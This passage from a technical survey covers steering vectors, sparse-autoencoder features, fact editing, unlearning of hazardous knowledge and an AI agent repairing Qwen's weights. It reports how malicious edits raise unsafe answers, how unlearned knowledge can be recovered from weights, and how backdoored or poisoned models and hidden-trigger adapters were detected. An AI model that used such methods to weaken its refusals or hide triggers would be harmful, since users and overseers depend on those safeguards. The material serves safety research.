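If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0, so a fluent essay about the bridge that ignores the user's question scores 0. An answer with full marks for concept and fluency but only 1 for relevance scores 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. The formula therefore penalises some side effects, much as the geometric mean in the ten-failure study penalised repairs that helped on only some benchmarks.

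Wu's team tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on five instructions and reported its score on five others. The table gives averages over both models and all layers, except for full fine-tuning, which the team ran only on the smaller model and 20 concepts. The last column shows how well a method detects the concept in a text, measured as the probability that it ranks a text with the concept above one without it.

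| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (a small trained change to the activations) | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA (a small trained addition to the weights) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction, trained to detect and to steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
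| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting came first and fine-tuning second, while simple directions and SAE features were far behind. The weak result for SAEs is surprising, because every concept on the list came from an SAE feature. Wu and colleagues partly blame the feature descriptions, which tend to focus on particular words and miss more abstract meanings. If a description is wrong, steering with the feature produces something else, and the judge counts that as a failure.

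The probe detected concepts almost perfectly but hardly steered at all. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected a concept also greatly improved detection without improving steering. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) found a similar split in Llama-3.1-8B for deception and for awareness that the stakes are high. A probe detected these best, while a difference of averages steered them best. For sycophancy the order was reversed, apparently in part because of the training data. The best layer for steering could also come well before the best layer for detection. A direction chosen because it detects a fault well may therefore be poor at correcting it.

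AxBench is a limited guide to safety. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that the benchmark's concepts are often very fine-grained and that its instructions are sampled at random rather than designed to test particular concepts. AxBench also asks methods to add a topic, whereas a safety fix usually has to remove a behaviour.

### Closing the gap with prompting

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained steering vectors on preferences. For an instruction x, let y_c be an answer that contains the concept and y an ordinary answer. With the vector added, training increases

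Δ⁺ = (β⁺/|y_c|) log p₊(y_c | x) − (1/|y|) log p₊(y | x)

where p₊ is the probability under the steered model and |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. The factor β⁺ is at least 1 and grows when the original model finds the concept answer unlikely. A second quantity, Δ⁻, swaps the two answers, and the program computes it with any positive component along the vector ablated. The loss is −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), averaged over the examples.

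This resembles the DPO loss without its reference model. The team dropped the reference model because the original model is extremely unlikely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in a programming answer, so a term tying the new model to the original would work against the steering.

The new vector beat prompting at one layer of Gemma-2-2B, scoring 0.756 against 0.698. It still lost on larger models, scoring 0.892 against 1.075 at the better layer of Gemma-2-9B and 1.269 against 1.547 on Gemma-3-27B. Most of the progress since AxBench seems to have come from better training in general rather than from training on preferences. In AxBench, a vector trained by imitation averaged 0.026 across the four Gemma-2 settings. More tuning and randomly varying the steering strength during training raised that to 0.650, and training on preferences added only another 0.07. A low score on such a benchmark can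 therefore reflect a poor training recipe more than a limit of steering.

The team also tested suppression, which is closer to what a safety fix has to do. Users asked for a concept, and either a system message or the vector applied in reverse had to keep it out of the answer. Prompting again scored higher, at 1.258 to 1.031 on Gemma-3-27B. The vector did better when users told the model to ignore its system message, scoring 0.734 on the same model in a test of 20 rule-like behaviours, compared with 0.275 for the system message. Larger models are better at following instructions, including an attacker's. Against a long series of examples that broke the rule, the vector did about as well on Gemma-3-12B as a system message placed after the user's text.

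Steering with SAE features has improved too. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the features' automatic descriptions with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer forums. For each forum, they kept the 50 best-matching feature-tag pairs and chose a separate steering strength for each pair. For several forums, features in Gemma-2-9B steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting.

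The comparison somewhat favours the features, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's original concepts, while these features were the best matches from a large set. Prompting also scored higher with the new tags, which suggests that the tags were easier. Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering with features as a controlled form of damage, more useful for research than in a product.

A steering vector can also combine many features. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, calculated combinations meant to make a model ask a particular kind of question, such as one about causes or alternatives. On Gemma-2-9B, steering with these combinations beat a written instruction for five of the seven kinds of question. But the figures are the best results from many steering strengths tried on the test itself, and the questions became less fluent as the strength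 increased.

### What else changes

AxBench counts only two side effects, irrelevance and poor fluency. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma-2 models with a broader set of measures, including knowledge, mathematics, jailbreaks, social bias and truthfulness. They rescaled eleven of the losses to a common range and averaged them, then plotted the average against the strength of the concept at many settings of each method. This avoids comparing methods at a single convenient setting.

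No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing larger side effects on average. The strongest method, from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), trains steering to imitate the effect of a prompt and lets the strength vary from token to token. Its all-layer version, A-PSR, beats prompting on AxBench's own score. In the broader test on Gemma-2-9B, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average loss of 0.12 across the eleven measures. That average could hide a serious failure, because the losses add up to 1.32, enough for a total collapse on one measure and a substantial loss on another.

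In the same study, the team trained the methods in English and also tested them on unfamiliar prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B as changes from the unsteered model on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept gained: English | Concept gained: other languages | Relevance lost: English | Relevance lost: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
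| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The concept carried over to the new languages almost perfectly, but the side effects grew. With the difference of averages, the loss of relevance more than doubled. A developer who checked only whether the intended change had generalised would have missed this. Some of the growth may come from the team's choice of the strength that scored best on the English test prompts. But side effects also grew with prompting, which has no strength to choose.

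LoRA and A-PSR offer the fairest comparison here between fine-tuning and a targeted edit. A-PSR added more of the concept but LoRA did less damage, so neither was better overall. The distinction between the two methods is also small, because gradient descent sets the values in both. Directions computed without any training generally had the worst trade-off between adding the concept and limiting damage. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because the calculation doesn't account for how the direction affects the model's behaviour.

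Very weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores, and steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed the improvement. If steering only added noise, its direction would not matter. This suggests that the model's concepts are entangled, so steering one also shifts others.

Correcting one dangerous behaviour may worsen another. Siu, Crispino and colleagues built the benchmark SteeringSafety, first released in 2025 as SteeringControl, to study such side effects in nine areas of safety. Yang and colleagues cite it, along with Anthropic's experiments on bias features, as evidence that steering one concept can unintentionally alter others. Preventative steering against sycophancy also had a mixed effect on refusals. A fix for one safety problem therefore needs tests on other safety problems as well as on general knowledge.

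### Reliability from one prompt to the next

A steering vector can have a positive average effect and still fail on many prompts. Suppose steering raises the probability of the desired answer by 30 percentage points on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 20 points on the rest. The average gain is 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 20 = 15 points, which doesn't show that the desired answer became less likely on 30% of prompts.

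Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that for some concepts, a vector's effect on a given input depended substantially on spurious biases, which are features of the prompt unrelated to the concept. Vectors often generalised well to new kinds of prompt, but for several concepts they failed after a reasonable change of wording. Transfer was somewhat better when the model already behaved similarly on the old and new prompts, so a difference in behaviour gives developers a rough warning that a vector may not transfer well. However, Tan and colleagues say that nobody yet understands when and why a vector will generalise correctly.

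*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) identifies two more signs in the activations. Steering is more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of contrasting examples point in roughly the same direction as the average difference, and when the two groups of activations are clearly separated.

The average difference alone does not show how closely the individual differences match it. For example, (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) average to (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with that average. The differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) also average to (1, 0), but each has a similarity of only 0.45 with it. Both pairs give the same steering vector, which describes the second pair poorly. A developer can calculate these similarities before steering, and low values suggest that one direction is too simple to describe the behaviour. But agreement among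 the training pairs is weak evidence that the direction will fit prompts unlike any of them.

### Predicting a feature's side effects

In June 2026, Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to identify troublesome SAE features before steering with them. He took 300 features from each of four models and added each feature's direction at the last token of passages from Wikipedia. He then measured two things. Stability is the average of

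cos(Δ_i, Δ̄)

where Δ_i is the change in the model's scores for the next token on passage i, and Δ̄ is the average change over all passages. It equals 1 if steering has the same kind of effect everywhere. Collateral spread is the number of other features, at a later layer, that move by more than 0.05, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

The predictors can be computed without steering the model. They include how close the feature's direction is to those of its neighbours, how often the feature is active together with others, and how strongly its direction affects the next-token scores. The reasoning is that adding the direction d, scaled by α, to the activations changes the strength φ_j of another feature j by roughly α(∇φ_j · d), where ∇φ_j is the gradient of φ_j. A direction that overlaps with many of these gradients will therefore disturb many features.

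A simple regression on these predictors ranked features that were not used to fit it. Duan then steered with the features ranked highest and lowest on new passages. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking, and "n.s." marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Correlation: stability | Correlation: features disturbed | Stability: best vs worst | Collateral spread: best vs worst |
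|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61 vs 0.54 | 3.49 vs 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.88 vs 0.80 | 0.68 vs 0.71 (n.s.) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.17 vs 0.21 (n.s.) | 0.43 vs 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.22 vs 0.21 (n.s.) | 0.21 vs 0.28 |

The predictions were clearly better than chance, and using them to choose features in Llama reduced collateral spread by about a quarter. The best predictor in GPT-2 was crowding among neighbouring directions, while in Llama the effect on next-token scores was the best predictor of disturbed features. A developer would therefore have to refit the regression for each model, and probably for each SAE, since a larger SAE for Llama made the choice of features less reliable. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* had also found that overlap between directions explained only a small part of the side effects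 on behaviour.

The measures are also only an indirect guide to how steering changes a model's behaviour. Movement in other features need not change behaviour, and a small movement in a refusal feature could matter more than a large one in a punctuation feature. When comparing the best and worst features, Duan ignored the sign of each cosine, so a feature that pushed the output in opposite directions on different passages could still count as stable. Even the features with the best predictions had a stability of only about 0.2 in Gemma and Llama. The method may help a developer avoid the worst features, but it cannot replace tests of the steered model.

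### How cleanly models separate concepts

If each concept had its own component in a model, a developer could change one concept without affecting the others. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed to offer a way to find such components. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since reduced its work on SAEs after disappointing results with SAE-based classifiers.

Jørgensen and Hansen give a partial defence. With their tags, features brought the intended concept into the text nearly as well as a prompt did, so many features do control what their labels describe. They also cite evidence that SAE features respond to a narrower range of meanings than individual neurons do. However, they acknowledge that the features may not be a complete list of the model's concepts, and cite Paulo and Belrose (2026), who showed that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. At least some features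 therefore depend on how the SAE was trained and may not correspond to distinct parts of the model.

In October 2026, Goodfire claimed that most neurons in large models have one main function. If so, a developer could edit parts of the model directly, without relying on a second network's approximate features. But these neurons may also have minor functions, which could matter when an edit changes a neuron strongly.

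Even if a neuron has only one function, thousands of other neurons may share that function. In the toxicity experiments, the most toxic neurons accounted for only a minor part of DPO's effect. Editing a few single-purpose neurons could therefore leave other behaviour intact but remove only part of the fault.

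## Erasing knowledge and repairing faults in the weights

It is hard to say how far an edit to a model's behaviour should reach, but this is easier to judge for an edit to a fact. If a developer changes the city a model gives for the Eiffel Tower, it is fairly clear which other answers should change and which should not. Facts also matter for safety, because a developer may want to remove some of a model's knowledge entirely, such as how to make a virus more dangerous.

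### Writing a new fact into one matrix

In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first used a procedure called causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. They gave the model a prompt about the location of the Space Needle, then ran the prompt again with noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely. In the noisy run, they restored the original activations piece by piece. The MLPs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, mattered a lot for making "Seattle" likely again.

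ROME then treats the second matrix in one of these MLPs, W, as a store of facts. The vector that reaches W is a key, k, which stands for the subject, and the output Wk is the value that the store returns. To replace a fact, ROME needs the subject's key, k\*, and a new value, v\*. It gets the key by averaging over several short texts that mention the subject. It finds the value by gradient descent, which searches for an output vector that makes the model give the new answer. The new matrix then follows from a formula:

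W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)uᵀ / (uᵀk\*), with u = C⁻¹k\*

Here C is the sum of kkᵀ over a large sample of keys from ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*. Of all the matrices that do this, W′ changes the values for the sampled keys the least, in total squared distance.

For any other key k, the output moves by a fraction uᵀk/(uᵀk\*) of the full change. Suppose k\* = (1, 0), and the sample contains the key (0.6, 0.8) ten times and the key (0.8, −0.6) once. An edit that ignored C would use u = k\*, and the outputs for these two keys would move by 60% and 80% of the full change. With C, the output for the common key moves by 9% and the output for the rare one by 118%. The formula protects common keys by letting the outputs for rare ones change more. Researchers usually take the sample from Wikipedia, where requests for help with a crime are very rare.

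MEMIT, a later method from the same group, edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. Its developers used it to store 10,000 facts in one model. In *SAME*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on the newer Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 1,000 edits from CounterFact, a standard collection of false statements for a model to store. The edited model passed 99.5% of the tests that used the edited prompts, 93.8% of those that reworded them, and 82.0% of those on facts that should have stayed the same.

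### When one fact changes others

An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome should also change a model's answers about which country it is in and whether it is near the Seine. Rewording the prompt does not test for these consequences. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark of about 5,000 edits with questions that do. Some questions combine the new fact with another, some use a different name for the subject, and others concern facts that the edit should leave unchanged. The editing methods they tested often failed to make consistent changes, and a simple baseline that put the new fact in the prompt scored best. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found a similar weakness with questions that chain several facts together.

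The key-value formula suggests that this is because ROME changes what one matrix returns for one key. A question about famous landmarks in Rome starts from the key for Rome, whose value the edit was not meant to change. The model may also have learned separately that the tower is in France, in which case the old answer remains elsewhere in the weights. By contrast, a fact in the prompt is available to every layer, so the model can combine it with its other knowledge.

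What looks like one fact to a developer can therefore have several causes inside the model, so even an accurate edit to one cause may leave most of the fact's consequences unchanged.

### Where tracing points and where edits work

ROME edits layers chosen by causal tracing. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing helps by editing facts at different layers and comparing each edit's success with the strength of the tracing result at that layer. The two were almost unrelated. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact, and the choice of layer alone predicted success far better than tracing did.

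Tracing shows which activations carry a fact in the unedited model, but an edit can work anywhere a new vector can change the answer. There are many such places because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Bajwa and Poesio's steering experiments showed a similar mismatch.

The result weakens one argument for targeted edits. If an edit can succeed without acting where the model normally recalls the fact, its success is not evidence that the researchers have found the cause. An edit that only overrides a fault from elsewhere in the model would probably miss cases where the fault affects the output through a different part of the model.

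### Many edits can weaken refusals

Each edit disturbs other keys slightly, and the disturbances add up. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) found that models given long series of edits with ROME and MEMIT lost earlier edits and other abilities, gradually at first and then abruptly. A later method, AlphaEdit, limits each change to directions that the sampled keys do not use, which should protect ordinary facts. But Wang and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Instruct collapsed after 3,500 AlphaEdit edits.

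They mainly studied refusal. They used AlphaEdit to make up to 2,500 harmless edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then asked the model harmful questions. It gave unsafe answers 12.3% of the time after 500 edits, 21.0% after 2,000 and 17.9% after 2,500. They suspect that the final drop reflects a decline in the model's general ability. None of the edits concerned harmful requests, so a developer who checked only facts would have missed the rise in unsafe answers. Qwen3-4B-Instruct was less affected. Its rate of unsafe answers was 9.7% before editing and between 8.7% and 9.6% after 1,000 harmless edits, depending on the method.

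The team also replaced some of the harmless edits with malicious ones, which store answers such as "Yes" to "Are you a racist?" The table shows how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful questions after 1,000 edits. NSE is another method in the same family, and SAME is the team's own method.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: no malicious edits | 20% malicious | 50% malicious | Qwen3-4B: no malicious edits | 20% malicious | 50% malicious |
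|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSE | 13.0% | 37.4% | 54.7% | 9.1% | 29.7% | 39.1% |
| MEMIT | 12.4% | 50.0% | 55.4% | 8.7% | 21.6% | 25.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 14.0% | 54.1% | 61.1% | 9.6% | 53.6% | 31.0% |
| SAME | 12.0% | 31.7% | 43.7% | 9.0% | 10.6% | 16.7% |

AlphaEdit's lower figure for Qwen with 50% malicious edits is not evidence of better safety, because by then the model had lost so much general knowledge that it tended to give vague answers, which count as safe. Its MMLU score was 35%, compared with 68% for the model edited with SAME.

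SAME works by adding a safety direction to the edit. The researchers put the same harmful questions to the model with two different instructions, one demanding an answer and one telling it to refuse if the question is harmful. They then fit a linear map, T(x) = Ax + b, from the activations under the first instruction to those under the second. For an activation vector h, the safety direction is

d(h) = (T(h) − h) / ‖T(h) − h‖

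SAME favours changes that point along d, both when it searches for the new value of a fact and when it computes the new weights. It also limits each change to directions that don't matter for 20,000 Wikipedia samples or for a set of harmful questions that the original model answered safely. In the toy example above, this is like adding the rare key to the protected sample.

SAME helped a lot when some of the edits were malicious, especially in Qwen. With only harmless edits, it made little difference at 1,000 edits, though Wang and colleagues report lower rates than the other methods from 500 to 2,500 edits in Llama. After 1,000 harmless edits in Llama, however, SAME passed only 73.4% of the tests on facts that should not change, compared with 82.0% for MEMIT. It also protects only the behaviours that developers choose to protect, so a developer who also worried about sycophancy or bias would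 presumably need another set of examples for each.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. Unlearning is meant to remove it, so that a user who gets past the refusals finds nothing useful. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an unlearning method and a benchmark for measuring unlearning. The benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, written to indicate whether a model has dangerous knowledge without revealing that knowledge. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%.

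Their method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model on two kinds of text, using activations at one layer:

L = E[ ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² ] + α E[ ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖² ]

The first term pushes the activations h for texts x_f about the dangerous subject towards a vector with a random direction u and a fixed length c, so the later layers receive something meaningless whenever that subject comes up. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary texts x_r close to the original model's activations h₀. The constant α balances the two terms. Circuit breakers work in a similar way.

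For the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, RMU reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%. The overall MMLU score fell by only one point, from 58.1% to 57.1%. Losses were larger in virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the ones removed, so the method is not very precise at separating dangerous knowledge from closely related safe knowledge.

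A sparse autoencoder allows a more direct approach. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, looked for features that respond to biology in two small Gemma models. Whenever such a feature became active, they clamped it to a negative value. If the feature has strength z and direction d, the activations change from h to

h′ = h − (z + γ)d

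where γ sets how far below zero the feature goes. Setting the feature to zero, which corresponds to γ = 0, was ineffective. Clamping a single feature could remove the answers to some of the WMDP biology questions with little effect outside biology. To cover several topics, the researchers had to clamp several features at once, and the side effects were then as large as RMU's or larger.

If the feature held the knowledge, removing the feature should have been enough to erase it. Because a negative value was needed, the strong push in the opposite direction may instead be disrupting whatever the later layers do with the subject.

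### Gone or only hidden

A score close to 25% shows that the model no longer picks the right answers. A model that had never learned the subject would get this score, but so would one that still stores the knowledge and cannot use it in the usual way. Either is possible after RMU, because its loss measures activations at one layer, not what the weights contain. With toxic language, DPO left GPT-2 still storing what it had learned, since the neurons that promoted such language were still there.

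In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. They measured how much supposedly deleted information someone with access to the weights could recover, using a method that did not reveal the facts being tested. For information from the models' original training, accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, recovering most of the hazardous abilities of models treated with RMU with little effort. Anthropic's study of individual neurons, published in November 2026, also found that most of the unlearning methods it tested appear to hide knowledge without removing it.

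How much this matters depends on who has the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can stop users from altering it, so hiding the knowledge without erasing it may be good enough, although some attacks work through the prompt alone. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can change them, and the WMDP score is very weak evidence of what the model will be able to do afterwards.

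Knowledge that a model never acquired is harder to recover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts about dangerous biology from the original training data. The resulting models resisted attempts to teach them the subject for up to 10,000 training steps, far longer than models treated after training. They could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt. Filtering has to happen before training, however, so a developer who discovers the problem later would have to retrain the model from scratch.

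*Beyond Data Filtering*, described on Anthropic's alignment blog, presents a method that confines dangerous knowledge to a subset of the parameters during training, so that a developer can easily remove it later. Like concept-guided training, the method prepares the model for the edit, so nobody has to find the knowledge afterwards in weights that also do other things. But the developer has to choose which knowledge to confine before training, so the method cannot help with a danger discovered only afterwards.

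### A repetition fault in Qwen

Editing has worked better for some faults than for facts. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported an unusually effective repair in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make the small open model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics. Astra could inspect the weights with Python and run tests on practice problems, but could not train the model or compute gradients. The researchers call this weight-space programming.

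Astra found that Qwen often got stuck repeating its reasoning until it ran out of space, a problem Qwen's developers mention in their documentation. Astra traced the repetition to one direction in the output of the MLPs in layers 15 and 19, and removed this direction from 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. Arditi and colleagues removed a refusal direction from model weights in a similar way, but in Qwen's case another model chose the direction.

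The table gives the results Franzen (2026) reported in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*. MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems. The token limit was 32,768.

| Measure | Original Qwen3.5-0.8B | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, correct | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic), correct | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following precise instructions), correct | 21.0% | 62.3% |
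| MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

On MATH-500, the share of answers that finished before the limit rose by 60 percentage points, and the share of correct answers rose by 40. If the whole gain in correct answers came from the newly finished ones, about two thirds of those were right. The edit therefore seems to have let Qwen use an ability it already had. The repair was incomplete, since a third of the answers still reached the limit.

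The IFEval result is the most interesting one for generalisation, because Astra had practised on mathematics and IFEval tests something quite different. The Qwen edit tripled the IFEval score, while the winning repairs in the ten-failure study all lowered it. But Qwen had been getting stuck on both kinds of task, so the edit generalised to new tasks with the same fault. Nobody has shown that it corrected any other kind of mistake.

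### How much of the gain needed an edit

A developer may not need to change the weights to stop these loops. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) describes an audit by Carlos Toledo in which the original Qwen solved 44% of the MATH-500 problems with its reasoning mode off and other settings recommended by its developer. The MIT team tested both versions of Qwen with reasoning on and the same settings for each, so the results are not directly comparable. But Toledo's result suggests that the starting score of 7.9% was so low largely because of the conditions the team chose. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites another outside analysis, which found that the edit's advantage shrinks sharply under other sampling settings.

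Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that the MIT team did not compare the edit with such settings or with a direction found by ordinary interpretability tools. He also praises the team for publishing complete logs of every experiment, which let an engineer at Hugging Face rebuild the edited model and repeat its evaluation.

The procedure was slow and unreliable. The successful attempt took 20.3 hours, including a 4.7-hour service outage, and used 50 requests to run Qwen, each of which could cover hundreds of problems. With 25 requests, Astra's edit raised the MATH-500 score to only 14.1%. It raised the IFEval score to 39.9%, less than the 49.0% achieved with ten requests. The team made one attempt at each request limit, so the differences may be mostly luck.

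With this many trials, an agent could also find a good edit by search without understanding why it works, a risk that *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) raises for edits that improve a benchmark. In Qwen's case, fewer answers reached the token limit after the edit, which is some evidence against this because it shows the edit acting on the fault that Astra had identified. But an edit can work well somewhere other than where the problem originates, as Hase and colleagues found with facts.

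### One cause or many

The MIT team tried the same approach on Google's Gemma 3 270M, which is also poor at mathematics but rarely gets stuck. Its MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. On a single pass through 500 problems, that would be four or five more correct answers, which chance could easily produce. According to the Russian news report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* ("Like gene editing for neural networks"), Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local cause that an edit could remove.

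The contrast suggests that an edit helps wherever the fault it targets causes failures. Repetition can ruin an answer to almost any question that requires long reasoning, so removing it helps with both word problems and formatting instructions. Dropping a minus sign, forgetting a formula and misreading a question all lower the same mathematics score, but they probably have little in common inside the model. The score alone doesn't show whether failures share a cause. Before the edit, Qwen and Gemma had similarly poor mathematics scores, and a developer would have had to read the transcripts to learn that one model's failures came mostly from a single fault.

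Two models are weak evidence for a general rule. Gemma 3 270M has about a third of Qwen's parameters and may have had little latent ability to release. Astra's failure to find a shared cause doesn't prove that there was none, and nobody fine-tuned either model on the same practice problems for comparison. Fine-tuning might have fixed Qwen's loops too, and it might have made many small improvements to Gemma at once, which would suit a fault with many causes.

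The MIT team's other repair also addressed failures that all came from one missing step. Maier describes a small network that had to back a car up before jumping a ramp and had failed in all 256 attempts. After Astra changed 3.5% of its weights, the network succeeded in all 1,024 tests.

### Finding faults that nobody has described

In the Qwen experiment, Astra could run the model and see it repeat itself. A safety fault that shows only under rare conditions would be harder to find this way, so an agent that could spot one directly in the weights would be very useful. In the MIT team's own test, Astra had to tell from the weights which of two models was sycophantic, and it failed in all four attempts. It got three out of three right when it could also see the models' attention patterns on texts of its choice, but as Maier notes, guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

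Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute spent three days replicating and extending the MIT results, but did not repeat the Qwen repair. They confirmed that Astra can write small game-playing networks from scratch, and showed that these networks are programs in the form of weights. Two models independently translated the Breakout network into Python code that made the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. At recognising handwritten digits, which no short program does well, Astra's networks were right 50% of the time, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same size.

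A network of this kind is easy to edit because its author gave each unit a job. When the researchers instead trained networks on three new games, Astra could identify from the weights where things were on the board, but it mostly missed how the games worked. In one of these games, a version of Whac-A-Mole, it never identified which action hits the moles.

The team then tested whether Astra could find deliberate faults in language models by reading their weights, without running any code. In the first two tests, one of two small models had been trained to produce gibberish in response to a secret keyword. The other tests used adapters, which are small additions to a model's weights. One set of adapters gave the model a malicious personality, such as a habitual liar's, and another made it behave badly only when given a keyword.

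| What Astra had to pick out of each pair | Correct |
|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| Model poisoned by further training afterwards | 7 of 10 |
| Adapter with a malicious personality | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two levels of reasoning effort |

Guessing would get at least 7 out of 10 about 17% of the time, so only the first and third results are good evidence of an ability. Even when Astra chose correctly, it never identified the keyword or described what the faulty model did. For the model poisoned later, Astra mostly concluded, wrongly, that someone had trained the model to stop early. A developer could use such a result to decide which model to investigate, but not to design a repair.

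Fazl Barez, a researcher at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that Astra probably has these abilities only because its training included earlier experiments by humans. According to the same article, the models Astra repaired are thousands of times smaller than Astra.

Broader tests suggest that the Qwen repair was exceptional. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested several models on 42 tasks in reading, repairing, writing or compressing networks with up to 7 billion parameters. The best agents could read small networks and write working ones, but they could not yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. An agent working on a model like Gemma might therefore keep searching for a single fault that does not exist.
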